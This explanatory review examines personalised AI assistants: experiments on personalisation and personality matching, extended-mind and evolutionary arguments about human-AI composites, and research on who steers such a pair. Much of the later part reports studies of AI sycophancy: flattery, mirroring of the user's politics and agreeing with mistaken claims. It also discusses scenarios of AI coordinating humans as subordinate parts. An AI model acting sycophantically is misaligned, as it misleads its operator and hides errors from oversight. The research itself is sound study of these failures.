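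The claim about creativity is weaker still. Kelley and colleagues measured creativity as distance from the average campaign, so a campaign could score well just by being odd. Across all campaigns, the generic group averaged 53.7 and the personalised group 52.3. The personalised group scored higher only among the top third of campaigns by quality. The assistant could affect which campaigns reached the top third, so comparing only those campaigns loses much of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

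The paper's claim of synergy also rests on creativity. Campaigns by people with AI were more varied than those by GPT-4o alone, which scored 31.8, but this was just as true for people using the generic assistant. On quality, GPT-4o alone did at least as well as most of the human-AI pairs. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it cannot measure augmentation, the gain people get from using AI.

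Kelley and colleagues also tried to explain how personalisation worked. In their abstract, they credit improvements in the pair's memory, attention and reasoning, but the result for memory was not significant (p = 0.07). It became significant only when they pooled the two profile groups, one of which had the wrong people's profiles. They measured "reasoning" by participants' ratings of the assistant, including whether they would recommend it, so this measure may mostly reflect how much participants liked the assistant.

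The paper says that personalisation especially helped people with fewer marketing skills, but the test of this was not significant either (p = 0.11). Participants trusted the personalised assistant more and felt more confident in it, but they were not significantly less critical of its suggestions.

### Matching personalities

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, varied the AI's personality instead of telling it about the user. They measured the openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism of 1,258 people with a ten-item survey. Each person then worked with a GPT-4o agent instructed to be high or low on each trait, with the level chosen at random.

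The pairs had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a real think tank. The human and AI in each pair shared a live workspace where both could edit the text and choose or generate images, but only the human could submit an advertisement. The pairs produced 7,266 advertisements, and 1,168 other people rated them on text, image and how likely they themselves would be to click.

With five human traits and five AI traits, there were 25 pairings to test. The three largest effects on overall quality were all negative:

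| Human trait | AI trait | Effect on quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | −0.39 |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | −0.29 |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | −0.26 |

These figures need some care. For a person with a score of t on a trait, from 0 to 1, the model estimates the effect of switching the AI from low to high on one of its traits as

b + c × t

The table gives c in standard deviations. It compares people at opposite ends of the scale, so two people half a scale apart would differ by about half as much. A negative c could also mean that a conscientious AI helps introverts more than it harms extraverts. But conscientious AIs lowered text quality on average, so harm to extraverts is the more likely explanation.

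In all three pairings, the AI questioned or pushed back on its partner slightly less, and took direction slightly more, than an AI with the opposite instruction. Ju and Aral suggest that this compliance, a possible form of sycophancy, may partly explain the lower quality. They identified the pattern afterwards by having a language model label the chats, so it is not certain that compliance lowered the quality.

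Some pairings did help, but only on individual measures. For example, extraverted people wrote better text with an extraverted AI, and conscientious people produced better text and images with a conscientious one. No simple rule, such as matching similar personalities or combining opposites, explained which pairings helped, and Ju and Aral say they could not have fully predicted the results.

The experiment is better evidence that a bad match hurts than that a deliberately chosen match helps. It gave every AI random personality instructions, so no personality was chosen to suit a particular person, and there was no ordinary assistant for comparison. A company could use these results to avoid giving extraverts a conscientious AI. To show that matching helps, it would have to choose the pairings in advance, test them on new people and compare them with its standard assistant.

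People might not notice a bad match. No individual pairing had a significant effect on how participants rated the teamwork, although Ju and Aral note that the study was too small to detect weak effects.

The researchers then ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X. Advertisements rated one standard deviation higher for text quality had a 7.0% higher click-through rate, and those rated one standard deviation higher for image quality had a 3.9% lower cost per click, or about $0.30. The 7.0% is relative, so a rate of 1% would become 1.07%. This is good evidence that the ratings measured something that matters to advertisers.

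The link from personality to clicks is less direct. Ju and Aral multiply the largest pairing effect by the gain in clicks, 0.39 × 7.0%, to get about 2.7%. But 0.39 refers to overall quality and 7.0% to text alone, so this is only a rough estimate. (They also co-founded a company that sells AI personalisation services.)

### Longer use and real work

Participants spent an average of 19 minutes on the steak campaign and up to 40 on the advertisements. Neither experiment tested what happens after months of use, when the assistant has a long record and the operator has learned how it behaves, and neither took the AI away afterwards to see how people managed without it. Mistakes cost participants almost no money, since they received a flat fee and a small chance of a bonus.

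The experiments may also understate what personalisation can do, because both gave every version of the AI the full brief. An assistant personalised to an analyst is useful partly because it already knows what "the old model" means and what the finance director reads, while a generic assistant would have to ask. Neither experiment tested that kind of knowledge, which might save a lot of time without improving the final forecast.

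Field experiments could fill these gaps, but none published in 2026 seems to compare personalised and generic assistants at work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) shows that a company could run one. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly selected 647 customer service workers for an experiment covering 680,676 chats. Some supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats, while the others worked without it. All the workers with AI used the same system. A similar experiment could give half of the AI group an agent adapted to each worker's past chats, and run for longer than the original 17 days.

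### Which goals and which people

The direct evidence comes from people in the United States who do paid tasks online, producing short marketing material. Nearly all participants in the steak experiment had used a language model before, and almost three-quarters had a degree. The researchers set the goals, and strangers or language models judged the results. Nobody asked the participants what they wanted to achieve, although serving an operator's own goals is the main point of personalisation.

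There is plenty of evidence about AI advice on decisions such as forecasts and diagnoses, but very little about personalised advice. The chess experiments found large gains from fitting an engine to a particular partner, but the partners were programs. People with paralysis have gained a great deal from AI that helps to control a cursor or robotic arm, though those studies compared performance with and without the AI. No comparable test has measured whether the adaptation itself improves the work of teams, or of operators who have used the same assistant for years.

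## Can a human and an AI literally become one organism?

An analyst and an AI assistant could outperform every other pair in the company and still be two separate things, like a horse and its rider. People who say that a human and an AI literally become one usually make one of three claims. The cognitive claim is that the AI becomes part of the person's mind. The evolutionary claim is that the pair becomes a new kind of individual that natural selection acts on as a unit. The control claim is that the pair acts as a single agent, which raises the question of whose goals it pursues.

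Any of these three claims could be true without the others. For example, a beehive evolves as a unit, but few people think it has a single mind. A patient who said that she and her brain implant "became one" was describing an experience, and she could have had it even if all three claims were false.

### The extended mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins, and answered that the mind sometimes extends beyond the skull. (The two philosophers were not equally sure. A note on the paper lists them in order of how strongly they believed its central thesis, with Clark first.)

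One of Clark and Chalmers's examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it is part of how they work out the answer. If an implant turned the shape inside the player's head, most people would count that as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the head.

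Their best-known example is about memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

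They name four features that make Otto's case convincing. The analyst's assistant shares some of them.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | The analyst's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without it when it is relevant | Yes | Mostly, for forecasts |
| The information is easy to get at | Yes | Yes, except during outages |
| The person accepts the information automatically | Yes | In part, since the analyst checks holidays by hand |
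| The person consciously accepted the information earlier | Yes, he wrote it down | Often not |

The assistant does worst on the last feature. It writes most of its notes without being asked, so the analyst may never have seen many of them. Clark and Chalmers admit that this feature may not be essential, because people might also acquire beliefs without noticing, but they regard the other three as crucial.

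Automatic acceptance is therefore a bigger problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that human-AI teams fail mainly by accepting the AI's output automatically. A person who uses a language model well checks what it produces, so the model is "consulted, not extended". On this view, the better an analyst judges when to trust the assistant, the less the assistant is part of the analyst's mind. The same paper reports that Clark now takes a more favourable view. He, Smart and Clowes have argued that language models which look up stored information are built and used in ways that fit the extended-mind thesis. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that Clark also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that keep outside help from degrading a person's own thinking.

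The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because people check their own memories too. Someone who remembers locking the door may still go back and try the handle. The answer can also differ by kind of information. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter might hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about favourite meals. Similarly, the assistant's note that "the old model" means a particular spreadsheet could be part of the analyst's memory, while its forecast for Easter is only advice.

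### Coupled to a mind or part of it

Critics of the extended mind object that a tool can constantly affect someone's thinking without being part of it. Similarly, a diver depends on an air tank for every breath, but the tank is not part of the diver's lungs. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces this dispute to Adams and Aizawa in 2001 and Rupert in 2009, and treats it as still unsettled.

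Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the outside component lowers performance, just as removing part of the brain would. That does not answer the objection, because removing the air tank would also stop the breathing. Their argument about roles is better. Otto's notebook counts, they argue, because its contents guide his actions as a belief does, and an air tank does nothing comparable to what lungs do. A critic can still reply that the notebook differs from Inga's memory in ways that matter, because her memories change over time and come to mind unprompted, whereas the notebook stays as it is until Otto opens it. An AI's memory is closer to Inga's in both respects, because the software revises old entries and brings them up without being asked.

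Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, proposes a stricter test and sorts human-AI relationships into five levels.

| Level | What it involves | Shi's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | Removing the AI leaves the person's habits of thought unchanged | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | The AI organises or retrieves information, while the person keeps the goals and judges the results | Common today |
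| Recurrent coupling | Each partner's next step regularly depends on the other's, over a long period | Emerging |
| Partial informational integration | Shared records make future behaviour depend on the pair's history | Possible with agents |
| Constitutive integration | Person and AI jointly maintain and revise a shared record of events, which feeds into many kinds of thinking | Not established |

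The analyst and the assistant seem to have reached recurrent coupling, with some informational integration. To show that they had gone further, a researcher would need evidence that the analyst's recollections change the assistant's records, that those records change what the analyst later remembers, and that the shared content carries over into other activities, such as planning. An experiment could test for all three, but Shi acknowledges that this standard for a shared mind is a theoretical choice. A supporter of Clark and Chalmers could therefore accept the results and still say that Otto's notebook is part of his mind.

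### AI extenders

Otto's notebook only stores what he puts in it, while an AI also does some of the thinking. Hernández-Orallo and Vold therefore adapted the idea in *AI Extenders* (2019). They define a cognitive extender as something outside a person that is coupled to them and helps them think. If it is removed, the person loses at least as much as they had gained from it. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI.

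Suppose the analyst used to get 74 out of 100 forecasts right and gets 85 right with the assistant. If the score returns to 74 without the assistant, the analyst has lost only the benefit of using it. If the score falls to 70, the analyst has become dependent on the assistant and forecasts worse than before using it, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold call atrophy. If the assistant has taught the analyst its methods and the analyst still gets 85 right without it, the analyst has *internalised* those methods.

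They use A for the person and E for the AI, and distinguish extension, written A[E], from collaboration and replacement. In a collaboration, A + E, the person and the AI work together as separate parties. In a replacement, A ← E, the AI takes over. Translation software can fit more than one of these descriptions. Someone who has it translate a whole novel has outsourced the job, but someone who works through a text with it, leaving it the easy sentences and correcting its mistakes, may be using it as an extender.

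This distinction depends on the AI having no autonomy. If it pursued the task by itself, Hernández-Orallo and Vold would call the arrangement a collaboration. They also expected extenders to learn about their users and adapt their help, and warned that users could lose control if that help grew faster than the users' own abilities.

Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, reject two of these assumptions, arguing that an autonomous AI can still extend a person's mind and that an extension need not improve the person's thinking. They also distinguish between AI systems that partly constitute a person's thinking, those that complement it, and those that substitute for it.

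An example from Clark and Chalmers suggests that extending a mind does not always improve it. They imagine a Twin Otto whose notebook wrongly places the museum on 51st Street. If the notebook is part of his mind, he has a false belief and walks to the wrong place. An AI memory that misrecords what the analyst wants could likewise become part of the analyst's mind and mislead them.

The point about autonomy matters more now than in 2019, because many assistants carry out long tasks alone. When an agent spends an hour rewriting the forecasting code, its work is hard to describe as part of the analyst's thinking, since the analyst may not be paying attention to it. But much of what happens in a person's brain also goes on without their attention, so autonomy alone cannot rule extension out. A better reason for doubt is that the agent makes choices the analyst would not recognise as their own.

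*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) treats AI extenders as *distributed cognition*, meaning that the thinking is spread across the person and the device. The device doesn't have to be part of the person, so the question of whose mind it is doesn't arise. This describes the analyst's working day well enough, and it also suits a team, whose shared assistant would otherwise have to be part of several minds at once.

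### Responsibility for what the composite does

Suppose the assistant applies a wrong note about the old model, and the company buys far too much electricity. If the assistant is part of the analyst's mind, the mistake looks like a memory lapse, for which the analyst is responsible. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expected that people who stay in control of an extender would plausibly remain responsible, which could dilute the developer's responsibility.

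But the extended mind thesis can also expand a developer's responsibilities. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If an analyst's AI assistant is part of the analyst, a company that changes the assistant overnight has interfered with the analyst.

Neither conclusion requires philosophers to agree on where the mind ends. It makes more sense to ask who could have known about the error and prevented it. The analyst could have checked the spreadsheet, but only the developer could have changed how the software writes notes. Shi likewise argues that people and institutions should stay accountable, because current AI systems lack the control and moral competence that responsibility requires.

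An AI could also affect whether somebody is capable of responsibility at all. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) adopt three conditions for being a moral agent. The person must be able to choose freely, to consider moral reasons for and against an action, and to act on the result.

In one thought experiment, Mari has borderline personality disorder so severe that she cannot choose freely in some situations. A wearable device that improves her impulse control could let her choose freely in them, and so make her responsible for actions for which nobody could fairly blame her before. A device could also reduce its user's responsibility by undermining their autonomy.

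Praise and blame are harder to assign in the case of Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates during anxiety attacks. A smartwatch warns him when an attack is coming and suggests ways to calm down, and his behaviour improves. His intentions are as good as before, but he now needs less effort to act on them. Whether he deserves as much credit may depend on whether the watch counts as part of him, which Telakivi and colleagues stress is a separate question from whether it is part of his thinking. How much credit he deserves also depends on whether he is in control or the device is manipulating him.

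These examples are thought experiments, although much of the technology already exists. They are relevant to personalisation because the help would have to fit the person. A warning that calms Ilari might distract someone else, and a device with an exact model of what moves him would also be good at manipulating him.

### What makes an evolutionary individual

The evolutionary claim has a clearer test. A human and an AI would be a new evolutionary individual if the pair met the conditions for natural selection. Pairs would have to vary and produce new pairs that resemble them, and some of the differences between pairs would have to affect how many new pairs they produce.

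Separate entities have become one several times in evolution, when parts that had reproduced independently came to reproduce as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed multicellular bodies, and two kinds of microbe merged to form the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. Licklider's fig tree and wasp have not merged in this way, since they still have separate offspring.

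Selection can build up a better pair of human and AI only if offspring resemble their parents. Suppose half of all families use assistant A and raise 2.2 children on average, while the other half use assistant B and raise 2.0. If each child gets a copy of the family's assistant, A's share rises to 52.4% in the next generation and to about 72% after ten generations. If the children instead choose from the assistants on sale, and half of them pick each one, A's share stays at 50%, even though the assistant still affects how many children people have.

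Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that a simple rule could provide the missing inheritance without adding anything to human DNA. A law could, for example, require everyone to carry an AI device and have its contents copied to a new device for each of their children. Each child would then inherit both the parents' genes and an AI shaped by years of interaction with one or both parents.

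Rainey supports the idea with an experiment on bacteria. Sixty small wells each held a mixture of red and green cells, and the green cells grew faster. Every two days, the researchers picked 30 wells, used two samples from each to start 60 new ones, and discarded the rest. When they picked at random, the green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the wells with the most even mixture, both colours survived.

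The experiment shows that an outside rule can make selection act on a partnership, even when one partner would otherwise crowd out the other. Rainey expects the partners would then evolve ways of staying together without the rule, and cites theoretical models in which this happens. Among humans, the process would be far slower, because ten generations take 250 years or more. AI companies, however, replace their models within months. If every family's assistant received the same new model, most of the inherited differences between the assistants could disappear.

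People have always passed on tools, and Rainey considers whether the argument also covers a hammer. In principle it does, but an AI learns from its user and responds at once, so each partner can change the other much faster.

### Three routes to a human-AI individual

Rainey and Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that growing interdependence could eventually make humans and AI a single evolutionary individual. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey sets out three ways this might happen. "Autogenic" means that the new component comes from within the lineage it later joins, as AI comes from humans.

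Some contagious cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish are a partial biological precedent. Each began as one animal's own cells and now spreads from animal to animal as a separate lineage. So a lineage can produce a new evolving population from within, although these cancers still harm their hosts.

In one route, AI is a lasting part of society's infrastructure. It changes which people do well, but neither the AI nor the human-AI pair reproduces, so humans remain the ones that evolve. Rainey places today's large language models in this category. Companies retrain them and keep the improvements, so the models change cumulatively without having offspring. A borderline case would be if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

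In another scenario, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as lineages of their own, then form lasting partnerships with humans. This would resemble the merger of the two microbes. It would also bring the usual conflicts between partners, because what helps an AI lineage spread may not help the people who use it.

The remaining route is inherited AI, as in the thought experiment with the children's devices. Rainey considers it the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, because the human-AI pair itself would have parents and offspring.

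Today's personalised assistants meet only part of the test:

| Condition | Does the human-AI pair meet it? |
|---|---|
| Pairs differ from one another | Yes, because user models and habits differ |
| The differences affect how many children people have | Possibly, for example through advice on relationships |
| A child's pair resembles the parents' pair | Barely, because no rule passes the user model on |
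| The pair reproduces as a unit | No |

Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones, apps and subscriptions, sometimes with their data. But this happens only occasionally, and a parent's old phone normally builds up a different user model once a child starts using it. Personalisation may work against inheritance, because the better an assistant adapts to the child, the less it resembles the parent's.

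For teams, another of Rainey's examples seems more plausible. A company could store its routines, training material and ways of making decisions in an AI system. If it copied that system to a new branch, which recruited its own staff, the branch would resemble its parent. Competition between companies could then select among these business-AI composites without waiting for new human generations. Someone would still need to show that the copies stayed similar enough for selection to have a lasting effect.

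The evolutionary argument has become more cautious. In 2023, Rainey called human-AI transitions "imminently realizable". The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that the newer paper only clarifies how people could recognise such a transition and does not predict one. A press release on idw, a German science news service, says the outcome will depend less on technology than on how societies and institutions shape the relationship between humans and AI. The introduction to the journal issue that carried the 2023 article, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, also calls this line of enquiry "more speculative" than others in the issue.

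### Who steers

Even if a human and an AI form a single unit, it matters whose goals determine what the unit does. One of them could control it alone, as only the front rider steers a tandem bicycle.

One way to find out who is steering the pair is to change one party's goals and see whether the joint behaviour changes to match. If the analyst decides that forecasting too little demand is worse than forecasting too much, and the forecasts rise accordingly, the analyst is steering. If the developer then retrains the model to sound more confident, and the forecast ranges narrow without the analyst noticing, the developer is steering too, although it is not part of the pair.

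*Cyborgism* is a proposal for using AI while leaving the human to direct all of the work. It circulated in 2023 among AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. Its supporters worried that handing research to autonomous AI agents would speed up the development of dangerous ones. They wanted to use base models, which are trained to continue a text but not to act as helpful assistants. They thought such a model had no goals that persisted through the text, so the human could supply them.

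The main example is an interface called Loom. The model writes several continuations of a passage, and the person chooses one, edits it or returns to an earlier branch. With practice, the person learns how the model tends to behave and can guide it without writing much. The person makes a choice at every step, rather than giving an agent a task and waiting for the result.

However, the model also steers the text, because it writes the options. A choice between 12 continuations carries at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits of information, and the model supplies the rest. The person's choices can still change the text greatly, since 50 of them allow 12⁵⁰ paths. But if all 12 continuations leave a mistaken assumption unchallenged, the person has to notice the mistake unaided.

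Critics of the proposal asked how to tell whether a person who had become part of a cyborg was still in control of it. Supporters agreed that the question was crucial and hoped the research would answer it. Their evidence that the method worked was mostly anecdotal. Some heavy users said they lost the sense of a boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text. That may make the work smoother, but it also makes steering harder, because people are less likely to reject an idea that feels like their own.

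Personalisation strengthens the objection, because the proposal included training models on a person's own notes and past interactions, and these models would tend to offer continuations the person already likes. Most current assistants are also further from the original design, since developers have trained them to behave in particular ways and complete tasks independently.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, start from the opposite assumption, that AI already shapes people's attention and choices before they deliberate. They argue that safety must come from *co-regulation*, in which the human and the AI constrain each other, and that controlling the AI from outside will not be enough. They propose that AI systems justify their answers, show uncertainty and draw on varied sources. They also suggest measuring how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's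 suggestions.

These design ideas are sensible, but they do not reduce the need for outside control. An analyst can question an answer, but cannot inspect the model's training or stop the developer from changing the model. Gutoreva and colleagues warn of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over judgement without thinking about it. Someone who does this is no longer regulating anything, so at least some checks have to come from outside the pair.

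### The argument from mitochondria

A more sweeping argument is that a single human-AI organism is the only stable future in which people still matter, because the four alternatives fail. If AI is humanity's enemy, one side eventually wins. If people keep AI as an obedient servant or lock it away, they lose out to competitors who give their AI more freedom. If AI rules, people become dependants whom it could eventually discard. The remaining option is a partnership modelled on mitochondria and their host cells, in which neither side can survive without the other.

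Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently and then partnered with another microbe. That partnership has lasted for well over a billion years, so it is a good example of stability, but it is a much worse example of partners keeping their independence. The other microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the mitochondrion lost most of its genes. Rainey (2023) notes that mitochondria still have a genome of their own and can copy themselves, but describes them as "in essence, subservient" to the cell.

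Rainey draws the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a merger will control the result. Selection acting on the merged organism would favour whichever part coordinated it best, so humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg also suggest that humans could become components of an entity that AI coordinates.

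The argument for partnership includes safeguards. For example, important actions would need approval from several groups of people using different AI systems, and AI systems would need regular human feedback to keep working well. But these are restrictions on AI, and by the same argument, competition wears such restrictions down. A company that found a way to train its AI without human feedback would gain the same advantage as one that gave its AI more freedom. So if competition makes obedient AI unstable, it should also destabilise mutual dependence between humans and AI.

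Mutual dependence would not be enough to make a human and an AI one organism. It gives each side a reason to keep the other alive, but a farmer and his cows also depend on each other, and they are still separate organisms.

### Telling a partner from a parasite

Fairclough pointed out that a symbiosis can benefit both partners or only one. Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, propose distinguishing the two cases by measuring how information flows between a person and an AI.

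In one scenario, a person gradually comes to depend on an AI because asking it takes less effort than finding things out. The more they ask, the worse they get at finding things out themselves, which makes asking still more attractive. Meanwhile, the AI learns about the person and, through them, about the world. Eventually the two become inseparable.

To study this, they built a simulation with a user, a machine and an environment, each of which can be in one of two states. The user, for instance, either knows the task well or does not. They then calculated several quantities. *Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one partner's state reveals about the other's. *Transfer entropy* adds a direction. From user to AI, it is

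H(AI's next state, given its current state) − H(AI's next state, given its current state and the user's)

Suppose an AI has two possible next states, and they are equally likely given its current state, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. If also knowing the user's state lets someone predict the AI's next state correctly 90% of the time, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits. The information transferred from user to AI is the difference, about 0.53 bits.

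In one version, the machine influenced the user strongly but changed slowly itself. Mutual information stayed high, which Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret as the two working as a cohesive unit. In another version, which they call parasitic, information flowed mostly from the user to the machine. The machine's entropy fell while the user's stayed high, and the user learned almost nothing in return.

The simulation does not show that parasitism arises by itself, because it was set up so that the machine barely influences the user. That setting is also hard to reconcile with the opening story, in which the user relies increasingly on the machine.

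More fundamentally, information flow can't reliably distinguish harmful assistants from useful ones. An assistant that takes notes for the analyst all day receives far more information than it gives back, so it would look like a parasite even if the notes were very useful. If an assistant constantly gave bad advice and the analyst followed it, plenty of information would flow both ways, and the assistant could pass for a good partner. High mutual information is also weak evidence that the analyst and the assistant form a single individual, since two colleagues who follow the same timetable would have it too.

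Hu-Bolz and Stovold have tested the measure only in simulation. They say the model is "not yet calibrated with real-world data" and plan to collect such data in user studies. Those studies would also need to record how the AI affects the person. A tick is a parasite because the dog is worse off with it than without it. Finding out whether the same is true of an AI means comparing people who use it with similar people who don't.

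## Does a personalised AI still correct its operator?

An assistant that agrees too readily can leave its operator worse off. *Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Models do this even with users they know nothing about. Information about the user increases sycophancy in most models researchers have tested, but the increase ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to 45 points.

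Suppose the analyst makes 20 mistakes in 100 forecasts and the assistant notices 16 of them, so four get through. The assistant then picks up the analyst's assumptions and stops objecting to a quarter of the mistakes it used to notice. Now it catches 12 and eight get through. The assistant has lost only a quarter of its objections, but twice as many mistakes reach the finance director. The analyst has no easy way to notice, because the assistant's agreement looks the same whether it rests on a check or on the analyst's own opinion. (Ju and Aral suspected something similar in their worst-matched pairs, where the AI pushed back slightly less.)

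### Where the agreement comes from

One source of sycophancy is training, since a reward model will score agreement highly if people tend to choose it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured this preference for agreement in three public collections of human ratings and found it weaker than many researchers had assumed. In the collection where it was strongest, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. People often preferred agreement when the user's claim was correct, which is not sycophancy. But on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the more agreeable answer to a mistaken moral claim won 23 percentage points more often than it lost.

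Those are averages over many people. A reward model conditioned on one user relies only on that user's choices, so if the analyst dislikes being corrected, nobody else's ratings will offset that.

Developers also train models with AI judges that follow written criteria, and these criteria can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write criteria for 20 values such as supportiveness. The criteria for "social harmony" favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. Small models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained to emphasise the values, against 36.9% when trained on the opposite criteria. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble; randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

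A profile in the prompt can affect a model's output without any training. If the profile records that the analyst expects mild winters, a forecast that assumes a mild winter is a likely continuation.

### Claims, self-image and viewpoint

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish *agreement sycophancy*, flattering or overly agreeable answers that protect the user's self-image, from *perspective sycophancy*, excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. Telling the analyst that a careless forecast was reasonable would be agreement sycophancy. It would be perspective sycophancy if the analyst always blamed the weather for a bad month and the assistant started doing the same. Each sentence of the assistant's explanation might be true, which makes the problem harder to spot or call an error.

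*OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, adds a kind of failure that matters mainly for personalised systems. The user refers to something that is not in the memory store, and the assistant responds as if it were. If the analyst says "as we agreed in March" and there is no record of any agreement, the assistant should say so.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Many tests of sycophancy use invented users. Jain and colleagues instead asked 38 US college students to use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one, averaging 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the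 answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered without context, then with a student's actual conversations, and then with a memory profile condensed from those conversations. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
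| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, although it contained less information. This is probably because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the facts about the user. They built the profiles with their own method because they could not test the memory features of commercial products directly.

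GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, did not change significantly with either kind of user context, though it already excused 41% of users without any. Llama 4 Scout did not show the profile effect, possibly because it wrote poor profiles. Its 25-point rise with conversations is less certain because the researchers had to discard the 38% of students' conversations that made the model produce gibberish.

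Some of the increase occurred without any personal details about the user. Long conversations on general topics alone raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

To measure perspective sycophancy, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain a possible government policy on each of ten political topics. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own politics. Adding the conversations made no significant difference by itself, but this kind of sycophancy got worse when the model had a more accurate picture of the student's politics. A very accurate picture raised the rating by a quarter to half a point compared with no picture.

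### Advisers and debating partners

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that the effect of personalisation depends on what the AI is doing. They gave nine models questions with and without a short description of an invented user, including traits such as age, job and personality. Another model then picked which of the two answers showed more of a given quality. If it picked the answer written with the description 50% of the time, the description made no difference.

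| Situation | Personalised answer more emotionally supportive | Personalised answer more hedged | Personalised answer more accepting of the user's framing or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% |
| Judging a quarrel | 64% | 68% | 51% |
| Debate | – | – | 70% |

When giving advice, personalised models were gentler but more often questioned how the user saw the problem, using the user's traits to suggest a different diagnosis. In a debate, they became more open to the user's opinion. Kelley and Riedl think a profile strengthens whatever role the conversation implies, so a model acting as an adviser uses it to diagnose, while one acting as a peer uses it to get along with the user. That is plausible, but they did not vary the role separately from the type of question, so the subject matter could explain some of the difference.

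A model can also be open to an opinion without giving in to it. In a further test, one copy of a model defended a position for ten rounds while another copy challenged it. Giving the defender a profile of its challenger did not significantly increase how often it gave up its position. It gave up more often when the challenger built the arguments around personal experience, or pushed for something pleasant now at the expense of a long-term goal. An analyst who says "in fifteen years here I've never seen Easter matter" may therefore persuade the model more often than one whose fifteen years appear only in the profile. Some of this effect may be sensible, because experience is evidence, but the experiences in the test were made up.

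On multiple-choice factual questions, personalisation did not systematically increase sycophancy.

### The right profile and the wrong one

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of knowing a particular user from the effect of friendly context in general. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented person. They tested 14 models and counted only agreement that the facts or circumstances did not justify.

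| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's own profile | +7.0 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| Conversations with personal content, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long technical conversation | −1.5 |
| The person's own profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |

The person's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Personal conversation also increased it, though by less, even when the conversation was somebody else's. So most of the increase seems to come from a profile that fits the claim, and a little from social context of any kind. The researchers describe the experiment as a stress test, and an ordinary week of messages from the analyst would contain far fewer traps.

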